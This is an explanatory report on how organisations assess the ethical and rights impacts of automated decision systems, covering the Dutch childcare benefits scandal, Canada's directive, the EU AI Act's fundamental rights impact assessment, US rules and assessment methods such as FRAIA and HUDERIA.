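# Ethical impact assessment of automated decisions: how organisations do it and whether it changes outcomes

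## What an ethical impact assessment is and where it came from

An ethical impact assessment is a structured process in which an organisation works out how a planned system will affect people's rights, interests and values, judges how serious those effects are, then changes the plan or drops it. The organisation usually starts before anyone uses the system. This report covers automated decision systems, which are software that makes decisions about people or supports the humans who make them, for example by supplying a score. Governments use them for benefit claims and visa applications, and companies use them to sort job candidates and borrowers.

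An assessment of such a system is usually called an algorithmic impact assessment, or AIA. Watkins, Moss and colleagues (2021) point out in *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments* that people use the term for a range of processes and documents, and that existing proposals differ on what counts as an impact and who decides.

### From past cases to a decision

A benefits office might receive more applications than its staff can read closely. It has records of past applications, including whether officials found each one correct. Developers turn each past application into a list of features, which are recorded facts such as income, number of children and hours of childcare. Machine-learning software then looks for combinations of features associated with incorrect applications and gives each feature a weight. The resulting model combines these weights into a score for each new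 application. The more an application resembles past ones that officials marked as incorrect, the higher its score.

A score has no effect until someone sets a threshold. The office might automatically pay applications that score below it and send those above it to an official. Suppose 30 of 1,000 applications contain a serious error. With a low threshold, the model might flag 200 files and catch 25 of the 30, leaving 175 people wrongly under suspicion (false positives). With a higher threshold, it might flag 50 and catch 12, which reduces the false positives to 38 but misses 18 errors. The office can't choose a threshold from statistics alone, because the choice depends on what it does to the people it flags. Being wrongly flagged does little harm if it leads to a phone call, but much more if it stops a payment the person needs for rent.

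The past cases also need care because they record what officials concluded, which may differ from what was true. If officials investigated one group of applicants more closely than other groups, they will have found more errors in that group, and the model will give its members higher scores.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used an automated system to score applications for the benefit that reimburses parents for part of the cost of day care. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reconstructs how it worked, largely from an investigation by the Dutch data protection authority. Developers compared correct and incorrect past applications and chose several dozen risk factors, each worth one or more points, including whether the applicant held Dutch citizenship. The tax authority approved low-scoring applications automatically. The highest-scoring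 applications went to a civil servant, who could label the applicant a fraudster but received no information about why the score was high. Payments stopped as soon as the system selected a family.

Much of the damage came after selection. The tax authority could reclaim everything a family had received because of a missing signature or a late personal contribution. These debts could reach tens of thousands of euros, and some families lost their homes. If a parent with the fraud label owed more than €3,000, the authority presumed intent or gross negligence without checking, and the parent could no longer repay in instalments. Parents who asked what they had got wrong often got no reply. The authority also had to show that the money it seized covered the cost of its fraud detection, which gave it a reason to seize more.

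The data protection authority called the tax authority's use of applicants' second nationality "unlawful, discriminatory, and therefore improper" (NL Times, *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality*, 2020). The cabinet resigned over the affair in January 2021, and the data protection authority later fined the tax authority €2.75 million.

Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that nearly 35,000 parents were wrongly accused over six years, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. That figure is uncertain. The state has compensated 44,000 people, but the newspaper NRC's sources believe that at least 20,000 of them were never victims, according to NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026). The finance ministry did not explicitly deny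 this, and said nobody could know without reassessing every file. Redress is also unfinished. In September 2026 the state secretary in charge warned parliament that the government would miss its end-of-2027 target unless the work sped up, according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026).

The tax authority had not assessed the model's effects on human rights before using it. Amnesty International argues that an assessment would have let the authority identify and reduce the harm, and calls for binding assessments whenever public bodies use algorithms in their decisions.

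This seems right for the citizenship factor, since anyone who listed the model's inputs would have come across it. It is less clear for the rest of the affair, because officials had plenty of warning and no obligation to act on it. In 2016 and 2017 four government advisory bodies warned that the design of the benefits system could push people into serious financial trouble. In 2017 the National Ombudsman recommended compensation in a non-binding report, and the government ignored it. According to Dutch News' *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data* (2024), the data protection authority found in its annual report for 2023 that "very little has changed" since the scandal.

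### How it differs from an audit and other checks

Organisations already run several checks that sound like an impact assessment. An audit checks how an existing system performs against a stated standard, such as accuracy or equal error rates between groups. DataKind UK's *Understanding the impact of algorithms* adds that the auditor comes from outside the organisation using the system. A common form is the bias audit, which New York City requires of employers that use automated hiring tools. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Working it out* describes bias audits as targeted and not comprehensive.

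Article 35 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) for high-risk uses of personal data. In a research ethics review, a committee checks that a proposed study treats its participants properly, mainly by looking at consent and risk. In a legal compliance check, a lawyer compares the plan with current law.

The terms "audit" and "impact assessment" overlap in practice. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* notes that some laws and policies use "audit" for what may be a self-assessment, such as an algorithmic impact assessment (AIA). *Examining the Black Box* (2020), from the Ada Lovelace Institute and DataKind UK, tries to clarify the terms by grouping bias audits with regulatory inspections, and risk assessments with evaluations of impact. The distinction is worth keeping because a system can do well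 on every related check and still be one that nobody should have built.

Suppose the Dutch tax authority had removed the citizenship factor from its model and retrained it on better records, so that every application it flagged contained an error and it missed errors equally often in every group. The model would pass an audit for accuracy and bias. But many of the errors would be missing signatures and late contributions, and if the office still responded to each one by stopping payments and reclaiming the full amount, the more accurate model would lead it to ruin more families, and faster.

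The other checks don't reliably catch this either. A research ethics committee would never see the system, because the office is administering a benefit, not running a study. A lawyer could approve it if the statute permits full recovery. A DPIA might catch the problem, because Article 35 covers risks to people's "rights and freedoms", and a generous assessor could count the loss of a home among them. Amnesty International considers the DPIA the wrong tool because it deals only with the processing of personal data and leaves out the social and economic circumstances in which the office uses the system. That is perhaps too strict, but a DPIA does focus on how data is handled, and in this example the data handling works.

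An impact assessment makes somebody responsible for asking what happens to a family after the software flags it, and whether the office should flag families at all while the penalty stands. The same scores might do some good if the office sent a letter asking for the missing signature, so the answer needn't be to scrap the model. The assessment therefore has to cover the software together with the rules and people around it. *Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Reisman, Schultz and colleagues, 2018) likewise includes in the "system" the training data, the history of discrimination in the setting, and the way officials read the outputs.

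### The stages of an assessment

Published instruments differ in order and detail, but the usual sequence has nine steps: screening, description, identification of affected people and values, rating, consultation, mitigation, decision, publication and review.

Screening determines whether a system needs an assessment, and the result depends heavily on the definition used. Reisman and colleagues give the example of a public servant who types up meeting notes and runs a spell-checker over them. A definition broad enough to cover the spell-checker would overload an agency with paperwork, while one too narrow could leave out the software that assigns children to schools. If the system is in scope, the assessors describe it. For the benefits office, they would write down the model's purpose, the data behind it, who sees the score, what that person may do with it, and how the office handles applications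 today.

Next, the assessors identify the affected people and what those people stand to lose. Affected people are those the system helps make decisions about, even if they never use it. Here they are the applicants, though their children also have a stake. Applicants might lose a secure income, equal treatment, privacy or a fair chance to contest a decision. The assessors then rate each impact by its likelihood and severity. Severity combines how grave the effect is, how many people it reaches and how hard it is to reverse. The assessors have to rate a week's delay for thousands of families and an eviction for a handful on the same scale, even though the two are difficult to compare.

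Consultation means asking affected people and outside experts whether the description and the ratings are right. Mitigation means making an impact less likely or less severe. The benefits office could drop a feature, raise the threshold, show officials the reasons for a score, or keep paying while it investigates. Then somebody with authority decides whether to go ahead, go ahead with changes, or stop. The office publishes all or part of the assessment and reviews it once the system is running. Reisman and colleagues suggest a new assessment every two years, with a lighter update if neither the system nor its setting has changed much.

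Reisman and colleagues want the assessment finished before the agency signs a contract, so that the public and elected representatives can push back before any harm occurs. An assessment that starts after signing can still lead to mitigations, but rejecting the system is expensive by then.

Completing the stages of an assessment does not by itself make anyone answerable for the result. Watkins and colleagues compared impact assessments in five domains (environment, privacy, data protection, public finance and human rights) and found ten components common to all. Several have little to do with the content of the form. An assessment needs a source of legitimacy (such as a law), an event that triggers it, independent assessors, an actor who gives an account of the system, and a forum with the power to demand changes to the system.

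The same authors distinguish impacts from harms. A harm is something a person experiences, while an impact is an entry that assessors construct to represent that harm in terms an institution can measure and act on. For example, "Payment delayed, moderate" might represent a month in which a parent could not pay the rent. Institutions need such entries because they can't manage harms they have no way of recording. The danger is that the entries stop reflecting people's experiences, so that an office reduces every number on its form while the families notice no difference.

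### From environmental law to the EU AI Act

Ethical impact assessments are modelled on American environmental law. The National Environmental Policy Act, in force since 1970, requires federal agencies to evaluate how a proposed action would affect the "quality of the human environment" before they commit to it, and to publish an environmental impact statement that outsiders can read and object to. Lawmakers later applied the same approach to privacy. US federal agencies have had to write privacy impact assessments for new information systems since the E-Government Act of 2002, and the GDPR introduced the data protection impact assessment (DPIA) across the EU in 2018. Companies have also commissioned human rights impact assessments, and Watkins and colleagues mention Facebook and Google among them.

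In April 2018 Reisman and three co-authors at the AI Now Institute, a New York research group that studies the social effects of AI, put these strands together in a proposal for public agencies. It has five elements:

- The agency assesses its own existing and proposed systems for effects on fairness, justice and bias across the communities they touch.
- It sets up a process for outside researchers to examine the systems and track their effects over time.
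- Before acquiring a system, it publishes its definition of an automated decision system, a list of the systems it has or plans, and its assessments of them.
- It invites public comment.
- The government gives people a way to challenge a poor assessment or a harmful use, before an oversight body or in court.

The proposal differs from a data protection impact assessment, which an organisation need not make public and which has no built-in review by outside researchers or way for individuals to bring a challenge. It would also apply however an agency obtained its software. The New Orleans police had received a data analysis platform from Palantir free of charge, which made the city council less likely to notice it. After journalists exposed the arrangement, the mayor's office let the contract lapse. The proposal would also have agencies require vendors to waive trade secrecy over information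 about testing, validation and unequal effects on different groups.

They warned that, without oversight, agencies could treat an AIA as a box to tick and forget. Outside review could also become unpaid work for researchers and communities, so they suggested a publicly funded oversight body. They added that assessors tend to see the effects on the dominant culture and miss the others, and gave an example from environmental assessment. Assessors of a highway project in Corpus Christi, Texas, failed to foresee that the road would further segregate a historically Black neighbourhood. Residents later reached a settlement worth millions of dollars.

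Governments adopted weaker versions of the idea. Canada's 2019 Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires federal departments to complete a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which Watkins and colleagues describe as a checklist-style version. It has no public comment period like the one AI Now proposed, and no right to challenge the assessment itself. The Algorithmic Accountability Act, a bill in the US Congress also from 2019, would have extended assessments to large companies, but it did not pass. By August 2021 there were enough policies for a first global study, *Algorithmic Accountability for the Public Sector* (2021), by the Ada Lovelace Institute, AI Now Institute and Open Government Partnership.

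The EU AI Act followed in 2024. It distinguishes providers, which build or sell a system, from deployers, which use it on people. Both have extra duties when a system is high-risk, meaning that it is used in a listed sensitive area or in the safety parts of a product. Article 27 requires certain deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA), which is organised by legal right.

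Methods for doing these assessments have developed more slowly than the rules requiring them. In May 2023, four years after Canada made the assessments compulsory, the research institute Data & Society launched a laboratory to develop and pilot ways of doing them. Data & Society's *Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab* lists among its questions what an impact is and how to measure one.

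## Which decisions must be assessed, and by whom

Lawmakers who make assessments compulsory have to decide which systems need one and who does the work. The assessment is supposed to find out whether a system could seriously affect someone, so lawmakers base the requirement on a proxy that an official can check beforehand. Canada uses the kind of decision the system contributes to. The EU lists sensitive uses and exempts software that plays only a minor part in them.

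### Canada: any part in an administrative decision

The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* gives five conditions that a system must meet before the directive applies:

- A federal department uses it.
- The department developed or bought it after 1 April 2020, or has significantly modified it since.
- It affects real clients, even if only in a pilot.
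- It makes or supports an administrative decision, which is roughly one that could affect somebody's legal rights, privileges or interests.
- It replaces or assists human judgment.

A system "supports" a decision, and is therefore in scope, if it gives an official a score, a recommendation or just a summary of the file, even if a human makes the final decision. The technique doesn't matter, and the guide lists hand-written rules and regression alongside neural networks. Software that involves no judgment is out of scope, such as a program that rejects applicants under 18 because a regulation sets that limit, or one that checks whether an applicant has filled in every mandatory field.

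The department that uses the system has to assess it, regardless of who built it. The department has to reassess the system if it later applies it to a different population or adds to what the system can do, but not for routine maintenance.

The directive is much narrower in which organisations it binds. It applies to about 97 federal institutions and to no private companies. Some federal bodies are exempt because of the statutes that govern them, including the Canada Revenue Agency, which pays the national child benefit. If that agency copied the Dutch childcare system, the directive would not require an assessment.

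### The EU: a list of uses, minus a filter

Annex III of the EU AI Act lists high-risk uses in eight areas, including education, employment, essential services, law enforcement and migration. A use not on the list is not high-risk under this part of the Act, however much harm it might do, unless the European Commission amends the list. The Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May for consultation, goes through the list with examples. Neither the draft nor the final version will be binding.

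Software that scores a person's creditworthiness is high-risk, but software that only sets the price of the loan is not, even if it uses that score. A scoring system built solely for holiday loans isn't high-risk either, because the Commission doesn't count such loans as an essential service.

Article 6(3) then lets some listed systems out again. The Commission calls this the filter. A system qualifies if its intended role meets any one of four conditions:

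- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as filing visa documents into fixed folders.
- It improves the result of finished human work, for example by correcting the grammar of a written decision.
- It detects patterns or deviations in past decisions, such as inconsistencies in a teacher's grading, and does not replace or influence the earlier judgment without proper human review.
- It does preparatory work for an assessment, such as translating an application.

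Meeting one condition is enough, with no further test of whether the system is risky, but the Commission wants the conditions read narrowly. A program that files documents by type can use the filter, but one that labels them "useful" or "less useful" can't, because that is already part of judging the case. Adding a human reviewer doesn't by itself make a system exempt. Nor does splitting it into harmless-looking modules, since the Commission would classify them together as one system.

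A system that profiles people can never use the filter. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their reliability, health or economic situation, so most systems that score individuals cannot use the filter. The Dutch childcare model would therefore be high-risk under the AI Act, even if its developers argued that an official looked at the file afterwards.

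The two tests agree on the most worrying systems and disagree about ordinary office tools:

| What the software does | Canada's directive | EU AI Act, on the Commission's draft reading |
|---|---|---|
| Flags benefit applications for possible fraud | In scope | High-risk |
| Summarises medical reports for an official deciding a claim | In scope | Exempt under the filter |
| Checks a form for missing information | Out of scope | Exempt under the filter |
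| Shortlists candidates for a government job | In scope | High-risk, and the deployer must assess it |
| Shortlists candidates for a job at a private company | Out of scope | High-risk, but the deployer normally need not assess it |

The medical summary is the most worrying case. An official with forty files may never open the original reports, and a diagnosis left out of the summary can then determine the outcome of the claim. The Commission's exemption depends on the official reviewing the relevant information before deciding. Whether that happens depends on the office and its workload, which the provider claiming the exemption does not control.

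The provider decides whether the filter applies, though, in what the European Commission describes as a self-assessment. If the provider applies it, the deployer is also freed from the high-risk duties. A company with an interest in selling a lightly regulated product therefore decides whether its customer has to do an assessment. The provider must document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database, and regulators can reclassify the system and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules. But amendments passed in July 2026 dropped the registration form's short summary of why the provider considers the system exempt. Outsiders will be able to see which condition the provider relied on, but will have to ask a regulator whether the reasoning is sound.

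### What Article 27 requires of deployers

For systems that remain high-risk, the Act divides the work between the provider and the deployer. The provider manages the risks that come from the design, and supplies documentation and instructions for use. A draft European standard for managing these risks, described in ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), covers risks to fundamental rights as well as to health and safety. The deployer manages the risks that come from how it uses the system. Deployers know the setting and the people in it, so they can spot dangers that the developers could not foresee, according to the recitals that accompany Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27 Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment for High-Risk AI Systems*. In the Dutch case, the developers could have removed the citizenship factor, but only the tax authority could have stopped demanding full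 repayment over a missing signature.

Article 27 of the AI Act requires three groups of deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA): public bodies, private organisations that provide public services such as healthcare or social housing, and any deployer that uses AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance. It exempts systems used in critical infrastructure. An ordinary private employer that uses high-risk software to reject job applicants does not have to carry out a FRIA. In *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025), the Spanish consumer federation CECU criticises this limited scope and what it calls minimal procedural safeguards.

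The assessment has six parts. Take the benefits office that scores applications for errors. Before first using the system, it would have to describe:

- the process in which it will use the score;
- how long and how often it will use it;
- the groups of people the system is likely to affect;
- the specific risks of harm to those groups, taking into account what the provider has disclosed;
- how staff will oversee the system;
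- what the office will do if the harm happens, including who is responsible internally and how people can complain.

The last part is about responding to harm that has already occurred. None of the six parts requires the office to assess whether the system's benefits justify its risks, or whether to use the system at all. An office could comply with the wording of the article by describing all the ways its system might ruin a family and providing an address for complaints. Consultation is optional, since the recital only says that deployers "could" involve affected groups and independent experts.

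*Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act*, an article in the *European Journal of Law and Technology*, offers a more hopeful reading. It argues that Article 27 sets a minimum, so a public authority may investigate further than the six parts require, or refuse to deploy a system, and the provider could not use EU internal market law to challenge that choice. Even if this is right, it does not make an incautious authority do more than the minimum.

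When the assessment is finished, the deployer notifies the market surveillance authority (the national regulator that enforces the Act) and sends it the completed template. Article 27 does not require the deployer to wait for approval. The deployer must update the information if it considers that something has changed. In similar cases it can rely on an earlier assessment, including one by the provider, so towns using the same software would not each have to describe it. Reuse works less well for the parts about local penalties and complaints, which may differ between towns.

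### When the duty begins

No deployer has to do a FRIA yet. The duty was due to start on 2 August 2026, but in July the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved it to 2 December 2027. According to the recitals, the delay was needed because late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities had made compliance harder than lawmakers expected. Before the change, the director of the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency had welcomed simpler regulation in general, "but not at the expense of fundamental rights" (FRA, 2025).

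Under the amended text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the high-risk rules apply to a system that was on the market or in service before the new start date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A bank could therefore keep an old credit-scoring model for years without a FRIA. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. It isn't clear how Article 27 will apply to them, because it requires an assessment before first use and some of these systems will have been running for a decade.

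On 16 November 2026 the European Commission published a draft of the template that deployers will have to fill in. *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* describes a questionnaire that follows the six parts of Article 27. The Commission's AI Office developed the questionnaire with input from the Fundamental Rights Agency. An explanatory notice covers who must do an assessment, when, and how the duty relates to the provider's own obligations. Comments are open until 15 January 2027, and the AI Office has also asked for volunteers among deployers to try the template on one of their own systems. The final version will be an online form, which should help small municipalities but also makes it easier to complete it without talking to anyone.

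### The data protection assessment in the meantime

Until December 2027, the main EU-wide duty is the older one in Article 35 of the GDPR. It falls on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. For a benefits system, this is normally the benefits office. The controller must do a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before any processing that is likely to create a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. Among the cases listed in Article 35 is systematic and extensive automated evaluation of people, including profiling, that leads to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on them.

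This test is broader than the AI Act's in some ways. It applies to private employers, has no closed list of uses, and covers software that isn't AI. But it is limited to high-risk processing of personal data, and the controller itself judges the risk.

Many deployers will have to do both a FRIA and a DPIA for the same system. The AI Act originally said that the FRIA should "complement" the DPIA where the two overlapped, which left it unclear how much a deployer had to write twice. As amended, Article 27 lets the deployer cross-refer to the relevant sections of its DPIA or copy them in. Deployers could already combine the two assessments, for example with DPD en xarxa's *DPIA-FRIA Model Template*, which has separate sections on whether a project needs each one. The amendment saves duplicated work and will do no harm where the DPIA is good, but if the DPIA only discusses how the deployer stores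 and secures data, cross-references to it will leave the rest of the FRIA with little content.

The GDPR may change too. In June 2026 the Council of the European Union (2026) was still negotiating the separate Digital Omnibus, which would amend it.

### The United States

The US has no general federal law that requires these assessments. In April 2025, the White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21, which told federal agencies to complete an impact assessment before deploying "high-impact" AI. The memorandum defined this as AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. "Principal basis" is a stricter test than Canada's "supports", and an agency could argue that a score doesn't meet it because the score is one of several things its officials consider.

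California's privacy regulator finalised rules in 2025 that require businesses to do risk assessments for certain uses of personal information, including the use of automated technology for significant decisions about lending, housing, education, employment or healthcare. That category covers technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, so a tool that advises a manager who makes the decision can fall outside it. The rules as adopted gave businesses until the end of 2027 to assess processing already under way.

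Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have required deployers of high-risk systems to carry out impact assessments from 30 June 2026, but the governor signed a replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026. According to Morrison Foerster (2026), the new law drops the impact assessments, the risk programmes and the duty to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) describes the remaining provisions, which cover transparency, documentation and consumer rights and apply when automated tools "materially influence" consequential decisions. The new law is due to start on 1 January 2027, but a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay it. Skadden's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026) notes that the date also depends on the state attorney general finishing the necessary rules in time.

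### Three hard cases

An immigration authority might use software that analyses a recording of an asylum seeker's speech to estimate which region they come from. The European Commission classes a nearly identical example as high-risk, even though an official makes the decision, because the estimate helps the official decide which parts of the asylum seeker's story to treat as proven. As a public body, the authority would also have to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA). Canada's test would also require an assessment.

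The software used around the language test is harder to classify. In the Commission's draft, a program that transcribes and translates the asylum interview counts as preparatory, provided its output is neutral. A program that highlights word-for-word differences between two statements is also exempt, as a narrow procedural task. But if the translation turns "uncle" into "father" in only one of two interviews, the second program will highlight the mismatch, and the official may conclude that the applicant is lying. The filter exempts both programs because neither evaluates the applicant. Whether software judges a case is a fair guide to how much it steers an official, but it is a poor guide to how much harm the software's mistakes can do.

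The second case is logistic regression, a simple statistical model that adds up an application's weighted features and converts the total into a probability. Canada's directive plainly covers it when it informs an administrative decision. The AI Act applies only to AI systems, which it defines partly by their ability to infer how to produce outputs. The *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) interpret that definition. Orrick's *EU Commission Clarifies Definition of AI Systems* (2025) reports that the guidelines exclude systems that improve or speed up established optimisation methods, "such as linear or logistic regression methods", with telecoms bandwidth allocation as an example.

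A regression used to decide who gets benefits seems to stay within the Act, as the Irish Council for Civil Liberties argues in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity*. A benefits model learns its weights from past cases, which is supervised learning, and the guidelines list supervised learning among the techniques that let a system infer. A deployer could still read the guidelines as exempting any logistic regression. The Act's recitals do exclude systems that only execute rules written by people, so a points system whose weights officials chose themselves could well fall outside the Act, even though the families it flagged would notice no difference.

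The third case is a general-purpose model, which can draft an email or rank benefit applications. Its provider may not know which of these a customer is using it for. The AI Act classifies a system by its intended purpose, as the provider describes it in its instructions, marketing and technical documents. If those materials present the model as suitable for almost any use, the European Commission would treat high-risk uses as part of the intended purpose. Forbidding those uses in the terms of service isn't enough if the sales material promotes them.

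If a benefits office uses a model to rank applications even though the provider has clearly and consistently excluded high-risk uses, the office changes the model's intended purpose and legally becomes the provider of a high-risk system. It must then produce the technical documentation and manage risks, as well as complete the FRIA. The original provider would normally have to help by handing over documents, disclosing known failure modes and giving access for testing, but under the July amendments it does not have to if it clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. The office would be responsible for assessing a model it did not build and may not be able to inspect. That is a strong reason not to use the model this way, and may be intended as one, but it can deter the office only if someone there knows the rule before caseworkers start using the model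 on applications.

### How wide to draw the line

The main argument for a narrow scope is that assessors have limited attention. An agency might have two people who can do a competent assessment and sixty pieces of software that affect its decisions. If all sixty need the full process, the two will start copying answers from one form to the next and spend no more time on the fraud model than on the translation tool. Delay can also harm people, such as an applicant who waits months for an interpreter because the translation software is still under review.

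An argument for a broader scope is that skipping a harmful tool is a worse mistake than assessing a harmless one, which only wastes some staff time. If a harmful tool is skipped, no one has the job of examining it, possibly for years, and the people it harms had no say in the matter. A narrow scope also encourages vendors to stretch the term "preparatory" to cover their products, because doing so saves them and their customers a lot of work.

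It is probably better to assess almost every system briefly and only the serious cases at length. Canada comes closer to this than the EU, because departments complete the same questionnaire for every system in scope and the score determines how much more they must do. The EU imposes heavier duties for a shorter list of systems. Its filter would be easier to defend if deployers had to confirm that a system is exempt, because they know whether officials actually read the documents behind a summary. For now, the Commission only encourages deployers to look up a product's exemption in the EU database before buying it.

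## How values are turned into questions an assessor can answer

Once a system is in scope, someone has to work out how it could affect people. "Is this ethical?" is too vague for a project team to answer, so the designers of assessments break it into smaller questions. Those questions depend on whether the designers start from the rights in treaties and constitutions, principles published by an international body, or what the people affected say matters to them.

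### Values, rights, interests and harms

A value is something people consider important, such as dignity, solidarity or being left alone. A right is a claim that the law recognises and its holder can enforce. An interest is anything a person or organisation stands to gain or lose, whether or not the law protects it. A harm is a loss that somebody suffers.

An assessor looking at the benefits office's scoring model would write a different list under each heading. The values might be fairness, support for families and careful use of public money. The rights would be equal treatment, data protection, social security and proper procedure. The list of interests would be longer and include people the other lists miss, such as the owner of a day-care centre who goes unpaid when the office stops a parent's benefit. It would also include the office's own interest in handling claims with fewer staff.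 The harms would be missed rent, debt and eviction.

An office can't easily dismiss rights, because courts enforce them, but an assessment based on rights can miss a loss that no right covers. A list of harms is the most concrete basis, but it includes only what the assessor foresees. An assessment based on values can include effects too diffuse for anyone to sue over. Gerards, Muis and colleagues (2026), in *Toelichtingsdocument Impact Assessment Mensenrechten en Algoritmes*, the explanatory notes to a Dutch instrument, give the example of government chatbots. One chatbot has little effect on society, but if every office replaces its staff with chatbots, citizens may lose all human contact with the state.

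### Starting from legal rights

Utrecht University developed the Dutch instrument, known in English as the Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment (FRAIA), for the interior ministry in 2021. The current version, *Impact Assessment Mensenrechten en Algoritmes* (Gerards, Muis and colleagues, 2026), was revised to cover the requirements of Article 27 of the EU AI Act, so a Dutch public body can use it as its fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA).

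A group of four to seven people, including at least a project leader, a data scientist and a lawyer, discusses the questions over several sessions. They begin with the problem the system should solve and the goal it should reach. Then they name up to six public values the system might serve and up to six it might damage. The next part covers the data and the model, and the one after that covers how staff will use the results. The group has to work out, for example, what unwanted outcomes the system's errors could cause and whether an employee can depart from its output.

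Rights come in the fourth part. The team brainstorms which rights the system could affect, then cuts the list to those it will realistically affect. Gerards and colleagues advise every team to check three:

- Equal treatment, because sorting people into categories means treating them differently, and past data may reflect discrimination.
- Data protection, because most of these systems use personal data.
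- Procedural rights and good administration, because people struggle to contest a decision if they can't tell how the system contributed to it.

As a rule of thumb, the team adds one or two more rights, depending on the policy area. For example, software that helps set the amount of a fine can affect the right to property, and software that searches social media for calls to riot can affect freedom of expression and the right to demonstrate.

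For each right on the list, the lawyer looks for legislation or case law that already settles whether the interference is justified. If there isn't any, the team judges how serious the interference is, whether the system will achieve its goal, and whether something less intrusive would also achieve it. If the team then can't conclude that the system is reasonable, it is instructed to stop and redesign it.

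In the last part, the team translates the goals and rights into interests and weighs them against each other. Gerards and colleagues admit that nobody can do this entirely rationally, because there is no objective way to compare cost savings with privacy or environmental damage. They prefer interests at this stage because the team can then count losses that don't qualify as rights violations. The drawback is that the team also weighs rights against interests such as the office's wage bill.

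A fixed list of rights is meant to help teams that have no ethicist, but those teams still need to recognise when a system affects a right. *FRAIA in action* (2024), by Utrecht University and Rijks ICT Gilde, draws lessons from 15 trials in Dutch public bodies. It reports that some organisations keen to take part could not always tell whether their technology affected fundamental rights.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has a broader, voluntary method called HUDERIA, which covers democracy and the rule of law as well as individual rights. The *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) begins with risk factors, which are features of a system or its setting that make harm more likely. One of its questions is "Is the AI system likely to be accessed by or impact upon children?" Another is whether the system's operators have enough training to step in when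 something goes wrong.

The team then goes through 17 areas of concern. Each comes with a description, examples of what AI could do, and the treaty articles that may apply. For each area, the team considers whether and how the system could affect it, and which groups would suffer most. The entry on physical and mental integrity refers to treaty articles on social assistance, housing and protection against poverty. A team assessing the childcare benefits model could therefore identify the risk that a family loses its home, provided somebody looks up those articles.

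### Starting from published principles

UNESCO's member states adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in 2021. UNESCO turned it into a questionnaire, *Ethical Impact Assessment*, in 2023. In the first part, the assessor describes the system, explains why the project needs AI, and records who is responsible for it and who has had a say. In the second, the assessor works through the Recommendation's principles one by one, including safety, fairness, sustainability, privacy, human oversight, transparency and accountability.

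Under each principle, the assessor describes the safeguards in place and the system's possible good and bad effects. For fairness, the benefits office would have to consider whether its past cases represent the people who apply now, and which groups could end up worse off. For sustainability, it would consider the system's energy use, which a team starting from individual rights could easily overlook.

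The principles are easier to agree on than to apply. Governments with very different legal systems could all endorse "fairness" partly because the word leaves open what a fair system would do. An applicant can't go to court over a UNESCO principle unless national law contains something similar. The questionnaire works best as a list of topics that a team shouldn't skip, and helps less when two topics lead to opposite decisions.

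### Starting from what people say they value

In the 1990s, Batya Friedman and colleagues began developing value sensitive design, a way of building technology around the values of the people it affects, including those who never use it. Designers move back and forth between three kinds of work. They identify who is affected and which values might be at stake, find out what those people think through interviews, surveys or observation, and study how particular features of the technology support or damage those values.

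*The Watcher and the Watched* (2006), by Friedman, Kahn and colleagues, shows what the second kind of work can add. A camera sent live video of a public plaza to a screen in an office overlooking it. The researchers surveyed 750 people walking through the plaza and interviewed another 120, some as viewers and some as passers-by. Most wanted at least some privacy even in a public place, for reasons that included physical safety, psychological wellbeing and not having given consent. More women than men had concerns. Unlike the men, the women raised them equally whether they were watching or being watched. An assessor working from a list of rights would have written "privacy" and might not have learned why people wanted it or how women's and men's concerns differed.

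The engineering association IEEE turned a similar idea into a formal process with its standard IEEE 7000, published in 2021. A project team describes how people will use the system. It then identifies values by considering what good and bad consequences the system could have, what widespread use would do to people's character, and which values people feel a duty to protect. The team ranks these values and converts them into requirements that engineers can build and test.

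In the benefits office, parents might say they most value an income they can count on. To reflect this, the team could require that an official speak to the family before any payment stops, and then program the software to reject a stop order unless the file records that conversation. Few teams working from rights or principles would get to a requirement this specific.

The weakness of this approach is that people can value things that hurt others. A survey of taxpayers might find strong support for checking foreign applicants more closely. Mantelero (2026), in *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI*, sets two separate tests for an AI system, which should be consistent with the ethical values of the groups where it is used and with the rights of the individuals it affects. The nationality check could pass the first test and fail the second, so the approach also needs a legal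 minimum.

### Whether to automate at all

An assessor can ask whether anyone should build a system before asking how to make it acceptable. Lawyers split this first question into two tests. For necessity, the assessor checks whether the organisation could reach its goal in a way that interferes less with people's rights. For proportionality, in the narrow sense, the assessor judges whether the goal is important enough to justify the interference that remains. The system must work to pass either test, because no interference is justified if the system doesn't achieve its goal.

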